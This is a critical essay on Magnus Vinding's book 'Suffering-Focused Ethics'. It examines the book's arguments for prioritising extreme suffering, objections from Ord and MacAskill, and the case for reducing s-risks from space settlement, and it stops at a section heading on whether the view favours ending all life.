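# Magnus Vinding's "Suffering-Focused Ethics" and what it implies for AI priorities

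## What does the book claim, and how do its claims fit together?

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering. People who hold these views consider it more important than making contented people happier, and usually more important than bringing more happy people into existence. In *Suffering-Focused Ethics: Defense and Implications*, Magnus Vinding (2020) defends the family in general and two stricter positions within it, then asks how someone who accepts any of them can best act. The eight chapters of Part I make the moral case. The ten chapters of Part II cover practical questions, including how to act under deep uncertainty, why to cooperate with people who have other values, what we owe to animals, how to avert very bad futures, where to give money, and why people doing this work should get enough sleep.

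Magnus Vinding co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering in 2020, the year *Suffering-Focused Ethics* came out, according to Sentientism's short online profile, *Magnus Vinding*. He has since placed the book in a series of three. On his page for *Reasoned Politics*, he writes that *Suffering-Focused Ethics* covers the moral foundations, *Reasoned Politics* the political side, and *Compassionate Purpose* the personal side.

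In section 0.5, Vinding recalls that he used to be a classical utilitarian, who holds that we should maximize total happiness minus total suffering, counting the two symmetrically. This view would in principle permit torturing one person if others gained enough happiness from it. He used to reply that such torture would never be the best option in practice, but he now considers that a cop-out because the principle would still permit it. He says he held his old position mainly because he avoided the subject and gave almost no thought to how bad suffering can get.

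Vinding discloses in note 8 to section 15.2 that his work on the book was partly funded by the parent organization of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with very bad futures. In the acknowledgments, he names the Effective Altruism Foundation as a supporter and adds that it does not agree with everything in the text. The funding matters little for the moral argument, which readers can check line by line, but it matters more for the advice on giving. He recommends research on reducing suffering as one of the best uses of money, and both the Center on Long-Term Risk and his own center do such research. He does say that the areas matter more than the particular organizations, and that the Center on Long-Term Risk was not short of funds.

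### The terms

Vinding defines suffering as an overall bad state of feeling at a given moment, and happiness as an overall good one. He follows the political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld here, and thinks no more exact definition is possible because one can only point to these states, as with the experience of redness. Since the definitions concern the overall state, a person can feel good and bad components at the same moment but can't be both happy and suffering. For example, a hiker near the summit may have aching legs and still be enjoying the afternoon. In Vinding's usage, the ache is an aversive component of an agreeable experience, and the hiker is not suffering.

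He calls treating these as the same "an egregious conflation", and several of his later replies depend on keeping them apart. He can answer the objection that a large amount of happiness surely outweighs a pinprick by saying that a pinprick may not amount to suffering (section 8.9). He can also object to reasoning from small pains gladly borne to the conclusion that vast joy could make up for vast agony, because the starting cases were of the wrong kind (section 14.3). The definition rules out the hiker's case, but not that of the patient who goes through a thoroughly nasty hour for the sake of a pleasant week. That hour is bad overall, so Vinding needs a separate argument for cases like the patient's.

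Vinding defines extreme suffering as suffering so unbearable that the sufferer cannot consent to it even when trying their hardest. In section 4.1 he adds that the sufferer must also judge, if only for a moment, that no positive good could outweigh it. Animals and some people in great distress cannot form such judgments, so he counts their suffering as extreme if it feels as bad as the suffering that others do judge unbearable. He concedes that an outside observer can rarely tell whether a given case qualifies. In practice, then, he asks us to reduce the expected amount of extreme suffering, which is the average across possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

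A has lexical priority over B if any nonzero amount of A outweighs any finite amount of B. Vinding prefers this wording to "infinitely worse", which he finds imprecise and which some readers would take as a stronger claim about infinite amounts of B.

The Asymmetry is a view in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with creating new lives. It holds that we have strong moral reason not to create miserable lives but no strong moral reason to create happy ones. This matters when we consider the future, since most of the people and animals who will ever live may not exist yet. Many of the people who think hardest about the far future are longtermists, who hold that effects on it should weigh very heavily in what we do now. They tend to worry first about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the future's potential value. A good number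 of them work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers or users intend. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond anything Earth has contained. Avoiding an existential catastrophe would not necessarily prevent such suffering, because humanity might survive and spread it through space.

### Three claims of rising strength

Vinding makes three claims, and readers who confuse them will misjudge many of his arguments. The most modest, which he calls his core claim, is that reducing suffering deserves a foremost priority in practice. Among other things, this means that it should take precedence over raising the happiness of people who are not in trouble. Within section 0.3, however, he shifts from "foremost priority" to "particular importance", and elsewhere he writes "special priority". Almost anyone could grant suffering particular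 importance, but someone who gives it foremost priority must be willing to favor reducing it in most conflicts with other goals.

In Chapter 4, Vinding makes a much stronger claim, that we should minimize extreme suffering before all else. He calls this the principle of sympathy for intense suffering. He argues that we should side with the judgment of those who are worst off, and they judge that nothing could make up for what they are going through. Reducing extreme suffering therefore has lexical priority over reducing milder suffering and over promoting happiness or any other good.

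In chapter 5, Vinding defends a version of this principle as an objective moral truth. This is a form of moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. He argues that the badness of extreme suffering, and the demand that it not occur, are facts about the experience itself that anyone who has it will recognize. He offers this as a fallible hypothesis and admits at the end of the chapter that his argument may do little to convince a skeptic.

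The realist claim implies the principle, and the principle implies the core claim, at least in a world with as much extreme suffering as ours. The reverse does not hold. One can adopt the principle out of sympathy or consistency while denying that ethics is objective, as Vinding says at the start of chapter 5. One can also accept the core claim while believing that enough happiness would outweigh any agony.

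The principle gives priority to *extreme* suffering, while the core claim is about suffering in general, so the step from one to the other needs some factual premises. Vinding argues in sections 4.5 and 8.11 that we often cannot tell which suffering is extreme, that intense suffering tends to become unbearable if it goes on long enough, and that people who train themselves to ignore mild suffering will probably get worse at responding to severe suffering. I find no obvious flaw in this argument, but it means that the principle implies the core claim in practice, not by logic alone.

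Even a classical utilitarian can accept the core claim. As Vinding points out in section 8.2, if suffering can be more intense than happiness and is also easier to bring about, then preventing it will usually improve total welfare more than anything else would. But this agreement depends on those conditions continuing to hold. A classical utilitarian who came to believe that future technology could easily produce intense happiness in large amounts would have reason to drop the claim, while someone who holds the principle of sympathy for intense suffering would not.

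None of Vinding's three claims makes suffering the only thing that matters, unlike strict negative utilitarianism, which holds that we should minimize total suffering, or total extreme suffering, and that nothing else counts morally. On that view, a paradise free of suffering is no better than an empty universe. Vinding's claims don't commit anyone to this conclusion. He says his principle and his realist position leave open what else has value, so a reader may also value happiness, liberty or the achievement of life goals, and prefer the paradise.

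It is less clear how far this separates him from negative utilitarians in practice. Once extreme suffering has lexical priority, other values can decide a choice only when the options contain equal amounts of it, or when nobody can tell which contains more. Vinding notes a strong similarity between his principle and what the essayist Brian Tomasik calls "consent-based negative utilitarianism". The philosopher David Pearce, who accepts the negative utilitarian label, also says that he does not question the value of making happy people happier; he denies only that it has value in a distinctively moral sense. In a joint introduction to the subject, Vinding and the philosopher Simon Knutsson write that they find it plausible that nothing has positive value for its own sake, though they add that their views do not depend on it. Vinding seems to differ from negative utilitarians more in what he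 asks of his readers than in what he is inclined to believe.

### One name for many views

Vinding deliberately asks little of his readers, telling them that they can accept the core claim without accepting every argument for it. He credits the term "suffering-focused ethics" to Tomasik and says he does not use it to make a novel contribution to theory. He wants a name under which people who disagree about the foundations of ethics can work together on reducing suffering.

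People with suffering-focused views disagree a good deal. Knutsson and Vinding include strong negative utilitarians, who care only about minimizing suffering or ill-being, and people with what they call weak negative views, who give positive well-being some moral weight but generally give suffering more. They also include ethicists who combine a central duty to reduce suffering with rights that protect life and autonomy. Another example is the philosopher Ragnar Ohlsson, who in 1979 proposed a categorical ban on benefiting people with acceptable lives when this would mean someone else's death, unbearable suffering or degradation. Some people with suffering-focused views apply the priority on reducing suffering mainly to politics and leave private conduct freer. Knutsson and Vinding treat being suffering-focused as a matter of degree.

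Because the coalition is so broad, its members can agree about famine relief or torture but disagree about a future that holds enormous happiness and a small share of agony. A defender of rights, a weak negative utilitarian and a strict one may well give three different answers about such a future, and calling all three views suffering-focused does not settle which answer is right.

### Predecessors, and the charge of leaning on them

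Vinding doesn't claim that the moral core of the book is original. The philosopher Karl Popper wrote in 1945 that there is no moral symmetry between suffering and happiness, and proposed replacing the greatest happiness for the greatest number with the least avoidable suffering for all. Pearce defended negative utilitarianism in 1995, and Vinding says that Pearce has probably influenced his ethics more than anyone else. Mayerfeld argued in 1999 for a strong duty to reduce suffering within a pluralist ethics that also includes respect for persons and their autonomy. Tomasik's essays supply much of the practical reasoning in Part II. Vinding notes that in 2016 Lukas Gloor and Adriano Mannino explored a view essentially identical to the principle of sympathy for intense suffering.

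Vinding mostly assembles existing arguments, though he adds the realist argument of chapter 5 and tries to draw practical conclusions. On its page for *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, the Center for Reducing Suffering describes the book as the most comprehensive presentation of suffering-focused views to date, and prints praise from Mayerfeld and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. Both are sympathizers, whom Vinding quotes in support of his case and thanks in his acknowledgments.

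One early reviewer complained online that many of the book's arguments take the form "philosopher X thinks that Y is true" without a proper argument for Y, and that Vinding could fall back on a less demanding position whenever one ran into trouble. The reviewer felt that the book was trying to persuade rather than explain. Vinding replied in the comments that he never retreats from the views he defends in chapters 4 and 5, and only points out which other suffering-focused views a reader might hold. He asked for examples. Another reader pointed to chapter 3, where he invokes principles from Derek Parfit, John Stuart Mill and Seana Shiffrin without explaining how these philosophers defend them. Vinding answered that he had not relied on Mill's principle and had mentioned it only as consistent with his conclusion. A later, more forgiving reviewer suggested reading the opening chapters as a compendium,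 though Vinding could have labeled them as one more clearly.

The text supports Vinding on Mill but gives him less support on Parfit. Parfit's compensation principle is that benefits to one person who is already well off cannot compensate for another person's burdens. Vinding gives little independent defense of this principle beyond reporting that Parfit thought it "clearly true". In section 8.9 he combines it with Shiffrin's principle, that we may never harm people without their consent merely to give them a pure benefit, and concludes that we may not impose even the mildest suffering on someone without consent for the sake of happiness. Yet Parfit also believed that the good lives of some people could compensate for the bad lives of others. Vinding notes this in a footnote and faults Parfit for not reconciling the two views, but a reader could as easily take it as a sign that the principle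 needs qualifying.

The complaint is still too sweeping. Besides quotations, the early chapters contain thought experiments that a reader can weigh without trusting anyone, such as how many hours of the worst suffering one would accept in exchange for ten years of bliss. Any one of several independent arguments can also support the core claim, so it survives if a few of them fail. The realist claim is more vulnerable to such failures. Vinding told the first reviewer that he sees most of the earlier arguments as support for chapter 5, and in section 5.5 he does rely on them to rule out happiness as a counterweight to extreme suffering. They include the argument from chapter 3 that creating happiness at the price of suffering is wrong.

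## Why should suffering count for more than happiness?

### Helping the miserable or creating the happy

In section 1.1, Vinding begins the case for the Asymmetry with a thought experiment from Gloor and Mannino. One planet has 1,000 miserable beings, and another is empty. A traveler with time for only one trip can either give the 1,000 the means to live happily or create 1,000,000 happy beings on the empty planet. Gloor and Mannino expect that many people would choose to help the 1,000.

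This might show only that we care more about beings who already exist. Gloor and Mannino therefore reverse the case, so that either 1,000 happy beings become miserable or 1,000,000 miserable beings come into existence. They think most people would prefer the first outcome. They conclude that we care equally about the suffering of existing and possible beings, but care less about the happiness of possible beings.

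The numbers support a weaker conclusion. Suppose a happy life is as good as a miserable life is bad. Making 1,000 miserable beings happy is then a gain of 2,000 units, because each being both escapes misery and gains happiness. Someone who prefers this to 1,000,000 new happy lives must give each new happy life less than 1/500 of full weight. By the same arithmetic, the reversed case shows only that each new miserable life gets more than 1/500 of full weight. Anyone with both intuitions treats new happiness and new misery differently, but may still care far less about new misery than about existing misery. The intuitions may also be unreliable at this scale. Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), notes that people find it hard to feel any difference between the suffering of a million and that of a billion.

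In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a defense of longtermism, the philosopher William MacAskill rejects the idea that creating happy people is morally neutral. He favors the total view, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of the well-being in it, so every happy life makes the world better. If future people are well enough off, he writes, a civilization that lasts twice as long is twice as good.

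Neutrality about happy lives is also harder to maintain than it looks. Suppose a couple could have no child, a happy child with frequent migraines, or a different and equally happy child without them. If adding a happy life makes the world neither better nor worse, then having either child is as good as having none, so it is equally good to have one child or the other. Yet having the child without migraines surely seems better.

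Vinding later wrote *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* (2022), but his book already contains material for a reply. It cites the philosopher Christoph Fehige, who thinks we do no good by creating preferences and then satisfying them, and that what matters is avoiding frustrated ones. On this view, the migraines count against having the child who would have them, and nothing counts in favor of having either child, so the child without migraines is the better choice. The view is consistent, but it implies that creating anyone makes things at least slightly worse, because every real life contains some frustration. Vinding tells readers that they need not go this far, and that it is enough to give new suffering more weight than new happiness. But if new happiness has even a little weight, enough happy lives could outweigh a miserable one.

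Ordinary people don't clearly accept the Asymmetry either. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments in which 5,776 laypeople judged populations that differed in size and welfare. Caviola and colleagues found that people think creating happy people is good, rather than neutral, and creating unhappy people is bad. Stijn Bruers, who evaluated the paper for the Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research, had only weak confidence in this finding. He expects the answers to depend heavily on which populations people can choose between. The participants' judgments were unstable. Some even preferred to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised its average welfare, and prompting participants to reflect strengthened their preference for higher total welfare.

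### A day of agony for ten years of bliss

In section 1.2, Vinding asks how much of the worst possible suffering we would accept in return for ten years of the greatest possible bliss, if the alternative were ten years in an untroubled, neutral state. Many people would refuse any amount. Vinding thinks that those who would accept a full day are among the most willing, and even they demand about 3,650 days of bliss for each day of agony. He adds that hardly anyone would accept ten years of such suffering in return for ten years of bliss.

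A classical utilitarian can agree with this. If a day of the worst agony contains thousands of times as much suffering as a day of bliss contains happiness, then counting the two equally leads to the same answer. Vinding presents the test as evidence about how intense each can become, and quotes Adam Smith's remark that little can be added to the happiness of a healthy man with no debts and a clear conscience. The ratio therefore supports giving priority to suffering in practice, but not the claim that suffering matters more than an equal amount of happiness. The ratio is also a guess about choices made by people who have mostly experienced neither extreme. Vinding stresses that we cannot imagine the worst agony while we feel well, but we may be just as bad at imagining the greatest bliss.

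Survey evidence on a related question gives a lower ratio. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, participants in the Caviola studies wanted, on average, about 100 happy people for each unhappy person before they would create a new world. This question compares different people's lives rather than one person's agony and bliss, and a few very high answers could have raised the average a lot. Still, the result suggests that people who think a single happy life is worth creating may want much more happiness than suffering when they judge a whole world.

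Ord doubts that it makes sense to say that suffering counts for, say, ten times as much as happiness. Neither has a natural unit, so we need a common scale. If we measure both by how much they matter morally, a unit of one matters exactly as much as a unit of the other by definition, and the extra weight disappears. If we measure them by their contribution to a person's well-being, the extra weight will lead us to condemn trades that make people better off. Benthamite, who posts videos on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a physical unit, comparing the happiest and most miserable brains that could be built from the same number of particles. This gives the claim a meaning, but it's unclear why equal numbers of particles should matter morally.

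In section 8.5, Vinding instead follows the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who thinks pleasure and pain are so unlike each other that we can add up each separately but cannot subtract one from the other. Ord's problem doesn't apply to the figure of 3,650 to 1 either, because that figure compares days.

### Making one person suffer for others' happiness

If enough happiness can always outweigh suffering, we ought to torture someone on television provided that enough people would greatly enjoy watching. Nearly everyone finds this abhorrent, but perhaps only because the victim has a right not to be used as entertainment. In chapter 3, Vinding controls for this by comparing two cases in which pressing a button makes A torture B. In the first, this gives C great pleasure, and in the second, it saves C from even more torture. C knows nothing about A or B. The wrong done to B is the same in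 both cases, yet Vinding thinks that only saving C from torture could justify pressing the button.

Prioritarians, who believe that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, have another explanation, which is that C is much worse off when facing torture. Vinding replies in section 8.7 that if this were the full explanation, it could be right to torture someone with an otherwise good life to make badly off people happier, even if it relieved none of their suffering. He doubts that many prioritarians would accept this.

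Vinding also discusses Ursula K. Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973), about a city where everyone lives extraordinarily well except for one child, who sits starving in a basement, covered in sores. He asks whether we would create such a city, and says many of us would not, however many happy people lived there. Shiffrin's principle does not settle the case because it concerns harm done to people for their own benefit, but Parfit's compensation principle counts against creating Omelas. Parfit made an exception only when the sufferer loves the person who benefits.

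However, ordinary societies make trades like this all the time. People drive to the beach for fun, and every year some drivers and bystanders burn to death in wrecks. If no amount of fun can make up for such a death, it seems that we should ban pleasure driving. Vinding could reply, as he does about pinpricks in section 8.9, that happiness in the real world nearly always prevents some suffering. People who never went to the beach might be lonelier or more bored. This is plausible, but on his view the trips must prevent enough extreme suffering to make up for the wrecks, and it is far from obvious that they do.

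Ord's main objection concerns trades within a single life, such as going to the gym or sprinting for a bus to reach the theater on time. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness. If suffering counts for ten times as much as happiness, the trade is wrong, even though it makes everyone better off by their own judgment.

Ord's everyday examples are weak objections to Vinding's view. A sprint for the bus need not involve suffering in Vinding's sense, and the principle of sympathy for intense suffering gives lexical priority only to suffering that people cannot consent to. Vinding also suggests in section 2.4 that we often seek pleasure to escape boredom or craving, so these trades may reduce suffering overall. The objection is stronger in the case of a person who would accept a day of the worst agony for ten years of bliss. Vinding applies his principle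 within lives as well as between them, so he must reject this trade even if it affects nobody else. He justifies this by arguing that the same person would also reject the trade once the agony began.

### Whose judgment should settle the matter?

We usually let people decide for themselves whether a pleasure is worth the pain. In section 4.1, Vinding points out that this stops working when someone in bliss judges that the bliss could make up for any agony, while someone in agony judges that nothing could make up for theirs. He applies the principle of sympathy for intense suffering and sides with the person in agony.

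To show that giving suffering more weight than happiness fits common sense, Vinding imagines two children who must either both ride a roller coaster or both stay off. One would love the ride, the other would find it very unpleasant, and both would be perfectly fine without it. He thinks we should keep them off, and that common sense arguably agrees even if many more children would love the ride. That last claim is doubtful, because schools hold sports days that a few children dread, and few parents think the schools should cancel them.

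The case of Dax Cowart better supports the principle. In 1973 a gas explosion burned two thirds of his skin and destroyed much of his hands, eyes and ears. He asked to die, but doctors treated him against his will for 14 months. He later earned a law degree, married and described his life as happy. He still wished he had died instead of being treated, and believed no happiness could make up for what he had gone through.

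In section 8.4, Vinding answers a skeptic who compares agony to eating potato chips. People eating chips may care little about their health or how they will feel afterward, but we don't conclude that chips are especially important. The skeptic suggests that perhaps we should be equally wary of judgments made in agony. Vinding replies that a craving for chips rarely survives reflection, and that people sometimes keep eating when they barely enjoy it. He thinks a calm person lacks information about suffering, because we cannot accurately recall or imagine agony when we feel well.

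He adds that many people put suffering first even when they are not suffering, and cites a poll by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. By his account, "minimizing suffering" was by far the most popular goal for a future civilization, ahead of "maximizing positive experiences." The poll was an open online survey accompanying a book on the future of AI, and *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports results from the first 14,866 respondents. Because they chose to take part, they may differ a good deal from the general public. Someone can also pick reducing suffering as the best goal while believing that enough happiness would outweigh any agony.

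Cowart's testimony is stronger evidence because he held the same view during his ordeal and long afterward. But other survivors might decide in hindsight that their lives were worth the agony, and the principle gives their later judgment no weight against the one they made at the time. Vinding could say that memory softens pain, so survivors like Cowart who still condemn it are more credible than those who don't. But that would hardly justify ignoring everyone who disagrees with him.

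### Is a felt demand already an "ought"?

In chapter 5, Vinding argues from two premises that we ought to side with the sufferer and minimize extreme suffering, whether or not we care about it. The first is that suffering is bad in itself and has normative force, meaning that the experience itself gives a reason for it not to occur. The second is that extreme suffering has more of this force than anything else.

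Vinding argues that suffering is a part of the world with an "ought" built into it. He says that we experience directly, rather than infer, that agony ought not to occur. This is his reply to the many philosophers who think that no description of how the world is can by itself tell us how it ought to be. He compares denying the built-in "ought" to insisting that mathematics contains only lines and no vectors, which point in a direction.

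But feeling an urge doesn't by itself mean that we ought to act on it. Someone who panics on a safe airplane may feel an overwhelming urge to get out, but this gives nobody a reason to open the door. There is a reason to relieve the panic, but we can't judge which urges are worth acting on by their strength alone. Vinding thinks that asking for proof that suffering ought not to occur is like asking for proof that red is a color. Yet people who see red agree that it is a color, while people who have suffered disagree about whether ethics is objective. Even Metzinger, whom Vinding quotes at the start of the chapter, is not a moral realist.

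Vinding has a better answer for people who grant that agony is bad for the sufferer but ask why it should concern anyone else. When a man in agony takes a painkiller, it can only help his later self, whose pain he does not yet feel. If he has reason to help this later self, Vinding asks, why not a stranger? Memory and expectation connect him specially to his own future, but Vinding doubts that these connections matter morally. Many people will think they do, and they still need to explain why such connections should decide whose agony counts.

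The second premise needs separate support, since a man in agony knows how bad it is but is hardly comparing it with every possible good. Vinding asks us to imagine the greatest scientists who will ever live, making discoveries that will never have any practical use. In the next room, someone burns alive for as long as the scientists keep working. Vinding would stop the research immediately, and he thinks we should do the same whatever other good the scientists' room contained. Most people would probably stop the research. But those who think enough happiness could justify Omelas can say the same here, so the example gives them little new reason to change their minds.

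### From agony to headaches in small steps

Vinding also gives extreme suffering lexical priority over milder suffering. His example is the brazen bull, a hollow metal bull in which ancient executioners reportedly roasted people alive. He considers one instance of this torture worse than any number of mild headaches.

The sequence argument challenges the view that happiness can't outweigh agony. A year of very slightly milder suffering seems worse than a day of agony, and a century of suffering slightly milder than that seems worse again. Continuing this way, we eventually reach a very long period of mild headaches that is worse than the day of agony. If happiness can outweigh those headaches, it can outweigh the agony too.

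Ord's version uses ratios. He lines up levels of suffering from agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each level is only finitely many times as bad as the one below, then agony is only finitely many times as bad as a pinprick. With 100 steps that each multiply the badness by ten, for instance, agony would be 10^100 times as bad. Ord thinks a happy year can outweigh a pinprick, so enough happy years could outweigh agony. To avoid this conclusion, one must accept a break somewhere in the sequence, such as a barely noticeable increase in pain that makes it infinitely worse. Ord finds this very unintuitive, but can imagine someone accepting it if they had to.

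Ord directs the argument at what he calls lexical threshold negative utilitarianism, the view that no amount of happiness can outweigh certain amounts of suffering. Vinding acknowledges that chapters 4 and 5 of his book defend a similar view. Ord's simpler arguments concern stricter views. In one, he imagines a joyful utopia where someone pricks a thumb on a rose thorn, and objects to anyone who would reduce its inhabitants to a life of muzak and potatoes to prevent the pinprick. Vinding's principle does not require that, since a pinprick is nowhere near extreme suffering.

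Vinding replied to Ord in *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* (2022). Ord had written that he knew of no mainstream philosopher who had ever supported negative utilitarianism. Vinding lists several who have defended it or a similar view. He also complains that Ord's real target is the asymmetry between suffering and happiness, which many philosophers accept while rejecting utilitarianism. Knutsson (2016) had already criticized Ord for making strong claims without mentioning publications that dispute them. These are reasonable complaints about Ord's account of the literature, but they don't answer the sequence argument, which Vinding discusses in sections 5.6 and 8.10 of the book.

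One of Vinding's replies is that there may indeed be a break, perhaps where the sufferer can no longer consent. A spring snaps if it is stretched slightly too far, and a tiny increase in heat or pressure might likewise make suffering abruptly far worse. That would defeat Ord's argument, which needs the levels of suffering to form a smooth series. But whether such a break exists depends on how brains produce suffering, and Vinding offers only analogies from physics and a speculative theory about standing waves in the brain. Someone might also lose the ability to consent without their suffering suddenly getting worse, for example if their resolve gives way after hours of pain that has barely changed.

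He also quotes Knutsson's comparison with baldness. Some people are bald and others are not, but no single hair makes the difference. Extreme and mild suffering might also differ without a sharp line between them. This explains why we cannot find an exact boundary, but not why extreme suffering should outweigh any amount of mild suffering.

Another possibility is that the total badness of mild pains levels off as their number grows. If the first headache counts for 1/2, the second for 1/4, the third for 1/8 and so on, the total never exceeds 1, and torture that counts for 2 will always be worse. But then the millionth person's headache counts for almost nothing, although it hurts as much as the first. Vinding does not commit to any one of these accounts. He points out that people who reject lexical priority must also accept something difficult, namely that some number of mild headaches is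 worse than a full day in the brazen bull.

Vinding's own view implies that a split second of unendurable suffering is worse than any duration of suffering that the person can endure. He accepts this, but suspects that we underrate very short experiences. In section 8.12, he suggests that when we compare a second of agony with a longer period of headaches, we multiply both durations by a billion, so that the agony lasts more than 30 years. This makes the agony easier to take seriously, but it also makes the headaches a billion times longer, which we are probably no better at imagining.

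Vinding quotes Tomasik's remark that we can prioritize extreme suffering without knowing whether some theoretical amount of happiness could outweigh torture. Someone who thinks agony is 10^100 times as bad as a pinprick will agree with Vinding about almost any choice we face today, but might disagree about a future with so much happiness that it could outweigh agony even at that ratio.

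## Which futures does the book tell us to work for or against?

In chapter 14, Vinding asks us to work against futures in which suffering spreads through space. He doesn't claim that such a future is the most likely one, and allows that we may end up with hardly any suffering. He gives the risks of such futures (s-risks) priority because he estimates that space could hold more than ten million times as much suffering as Earth ever could. If this has a 1% chance of happening, the expected amount is more than 100,000 times Earth's maximum, and even a one-in-a-million chance gives more than ten times that maximum.

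Many people distrust this kind of multiplication when the probability is tiny, and it causes trouble for optimists too. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) considers the view that value grows in proportion to the resources a civilization uses. On this view, a 0.001% chance of a near-perfect future and a 99.999% chance of extinction is better than a guaranteed society of wonderfully happy people who stay in the solar system. Vinding needs to show that s-risks are more than a remote possibility to avoid resting his case on a similar gamble.

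### How likely are s-risks?

Vinding thinks an s-risk roughly requires that people settle space on a large scale and care too little about suffering. Serious projects to settle Mars already exist, and humanity's record gives little reason to expect that it will care enough. But indifferent settlers would cause vast suffering only if they also brought or created vast numbers of beings who can suffer. Vinding suggests that they might do this by extending factory farming into space or spreading wildlife there.

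Factory farming is Vinding's best precedent. Even Moorhouse and MacAskill write that the suffering it causes may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being over recent centuries. Knutsson (2019) reports in *The world destruction argument* that two experts rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from -10 to 10. They gave caged hens -8 and -7, but disagreed about chickens raised for meat, giving them 3 and -8. Whatever the exact figures, people have tolerated severe suffering on an enormous scale for cheap food. It is less clear that settlers in space would do so, because raising animals there might not be the cheapest way to produce food.

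Vinding adds that s-risks could come about in many largely unrelated ways. Suppose there are ten routes, each with a 1% chance. If they are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. If they share a single cause, so that all of them occur or none does, the chance is 1%. The routes can't be fully independent, because on Vinding's account they all require large-scale space settlement. If settlement had only a 5% chance, even a hundred routes could not bring the total above 5%. The 1% is also a guess, and at 0.01% per route, ten independent routes would give a total of only about 0.1%.

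Vinding also thinks s-risks are neglected, so early research on them may be unusually productive. He thinks they are easier to reduce than utopia is to create. He quotes David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, who compare creating a utopia to hitting a bull's-eye and think that steering away from broad classes of bad futures could take less precision. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that utopia is a small target. In their toy model, a future's value is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future achieves about 3% of the maximum value.

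People can improve the future without achieving the best possible one. Someone who raises its value from 10% to 20% of the maximum does more good than someone who halves a 1% risk of dystopia, unless the dystopia is more than 20 times as bad as the best future is good. Vinding would say it is far worse than that. His comparison therefore depends on how much weight we give suffering, as well as on which task is easier.

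### Can happiness make up for astronomical suffering?

In section 0.2, Vinding imagines a future population of 10^32 people, of whom 99.999999% are extremely happy and the other 10^24 have lives full of extreme suffering. He asks whether the happy lives can justify the miserable ones. In section 14.3, he calls this the astronomical atrocity problem and asks more generally whether any good we could achieve by settling space could outweigh the suffering it would bring.

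If a miserable life counts 3,650 times as much as a happy one, the misery totals 3.65 × 10^27 and the happiness almost exactly 10^32, about 27,000 times as much. The two balance only if one miserable life counts as much as about 10^8 happy ones.

More generally, if it takes *w* happy lives to offset one miserable life, a future is bad overall when more than 1/(1 + *w*) of its lives are miserable. Allowing for uncertainty about which moral view is right, MacAskill estimates that bads such as suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods such as happiness. The ratios below come from quite different questions, so they are only roughly comparable.

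| Happy lives needed to balance a miserable one | Where the ratio comes from | Share of miserable lives at which the future turns bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal weight and equal intensity | 50% |
| 10 | MacAskill's upper estimate | 9% |
| 100 | Average answer in the Caviola surveys | 1% |
| 3,650 | One day of agony for ten years of bliss | 0.03% |
| 100,000,000 | Needed to condemn Vinding's example | 0.000001% |

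Few people would give suffering a weight of 10^8, so most who condemn this future need another reason. One is that extreme suffering has lexical priority over happiness. Another is a strict form of the Asymmetry, on which new happy lives count for nothing and only the 10^24 miserable ones matter. Mayerfeld believes that no amount of good can outweigh suffering beyond a certain intensity and duration. Vinding illustrates this with a threshold at the intense lifelong suffering of 10^20 beings. His example contains 10,000 times that much.

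One could also believe that the value of happiness levels off while the badness of suffering keeps growing. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss views on which the value of good things has a ceiling so low that a happy society around one star could reach half of it. If bad things count separately, a civilization spread over 10^22 stars is less than half as good as possible when it devotes one part in 10^22 of its resources to bad things. They have doubts about all views with a ceiling, but think this kind is perhaps the least implausible. So longtermists who accept such a view have their own reason to worry about small amounts of suffering.

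Vinding stresses the absolute numbers and asks whether anything can outweigh billions of Holocausts. But the happiness in his example grows along with the suffering. At one in 100 million, an Earth of eight billion people would have 80 living in torment. Someone who would accept that world if everyone else were extremely happy should accept the larger version too, unless quantity itself makes a difference. It might if there is a threshold or a ceiling, but under lexical priority both worlds are unacceptable.

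Vinding, following Tomasik, also thinks the example greatly underestimates the share of people who would be miserable. With a weight of 3,650 on suffering, about three miserable lives in 10,000 are enough to make a future bad, so anyone who gives suffering a finite weight should care a great deal about the forecast share.

### Would expansion into space go badly?

Vinding takes his gloomiest forecast from the political scientist Daniel Deudney and the author Phil Torres. Torres argues that settling the galaxy would leave every society either at war with its neighbors or in constant fear of being destroyed by them. Deudney thinks large-scale expansion into space would make human extinction more likely, and wants people to see it as a threat to humanity rather than an escape from other threats. Vinding isn't certain they are right, but thinks we should study their arguments before making irreversible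 choices.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first settlers could keep what they claim. This would make perpetual war less likely, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce suffering, because outsiders couldn't stop a settlement's rulers from torturing their subjects.

Even societies that bargain rather than fight could cause a lot of suffering through threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources. Suppose people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out such threats. If good and bad things weigh equally, this lowers the value of the future by only about two percentage points, according to Moorhouse and MacAskill. If bad things weigh 100 times as much, the future is bad overall.

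Vinding expects space settlement to be very bad by suffering-focused standards, yet he warns against opposing it dogmatically, because if compassionate people give up on space, less compassionate ones may take their place. If settlement can't be avoided, he would rather it be done by people who care about suffering.

### Does the view favor ending all life?

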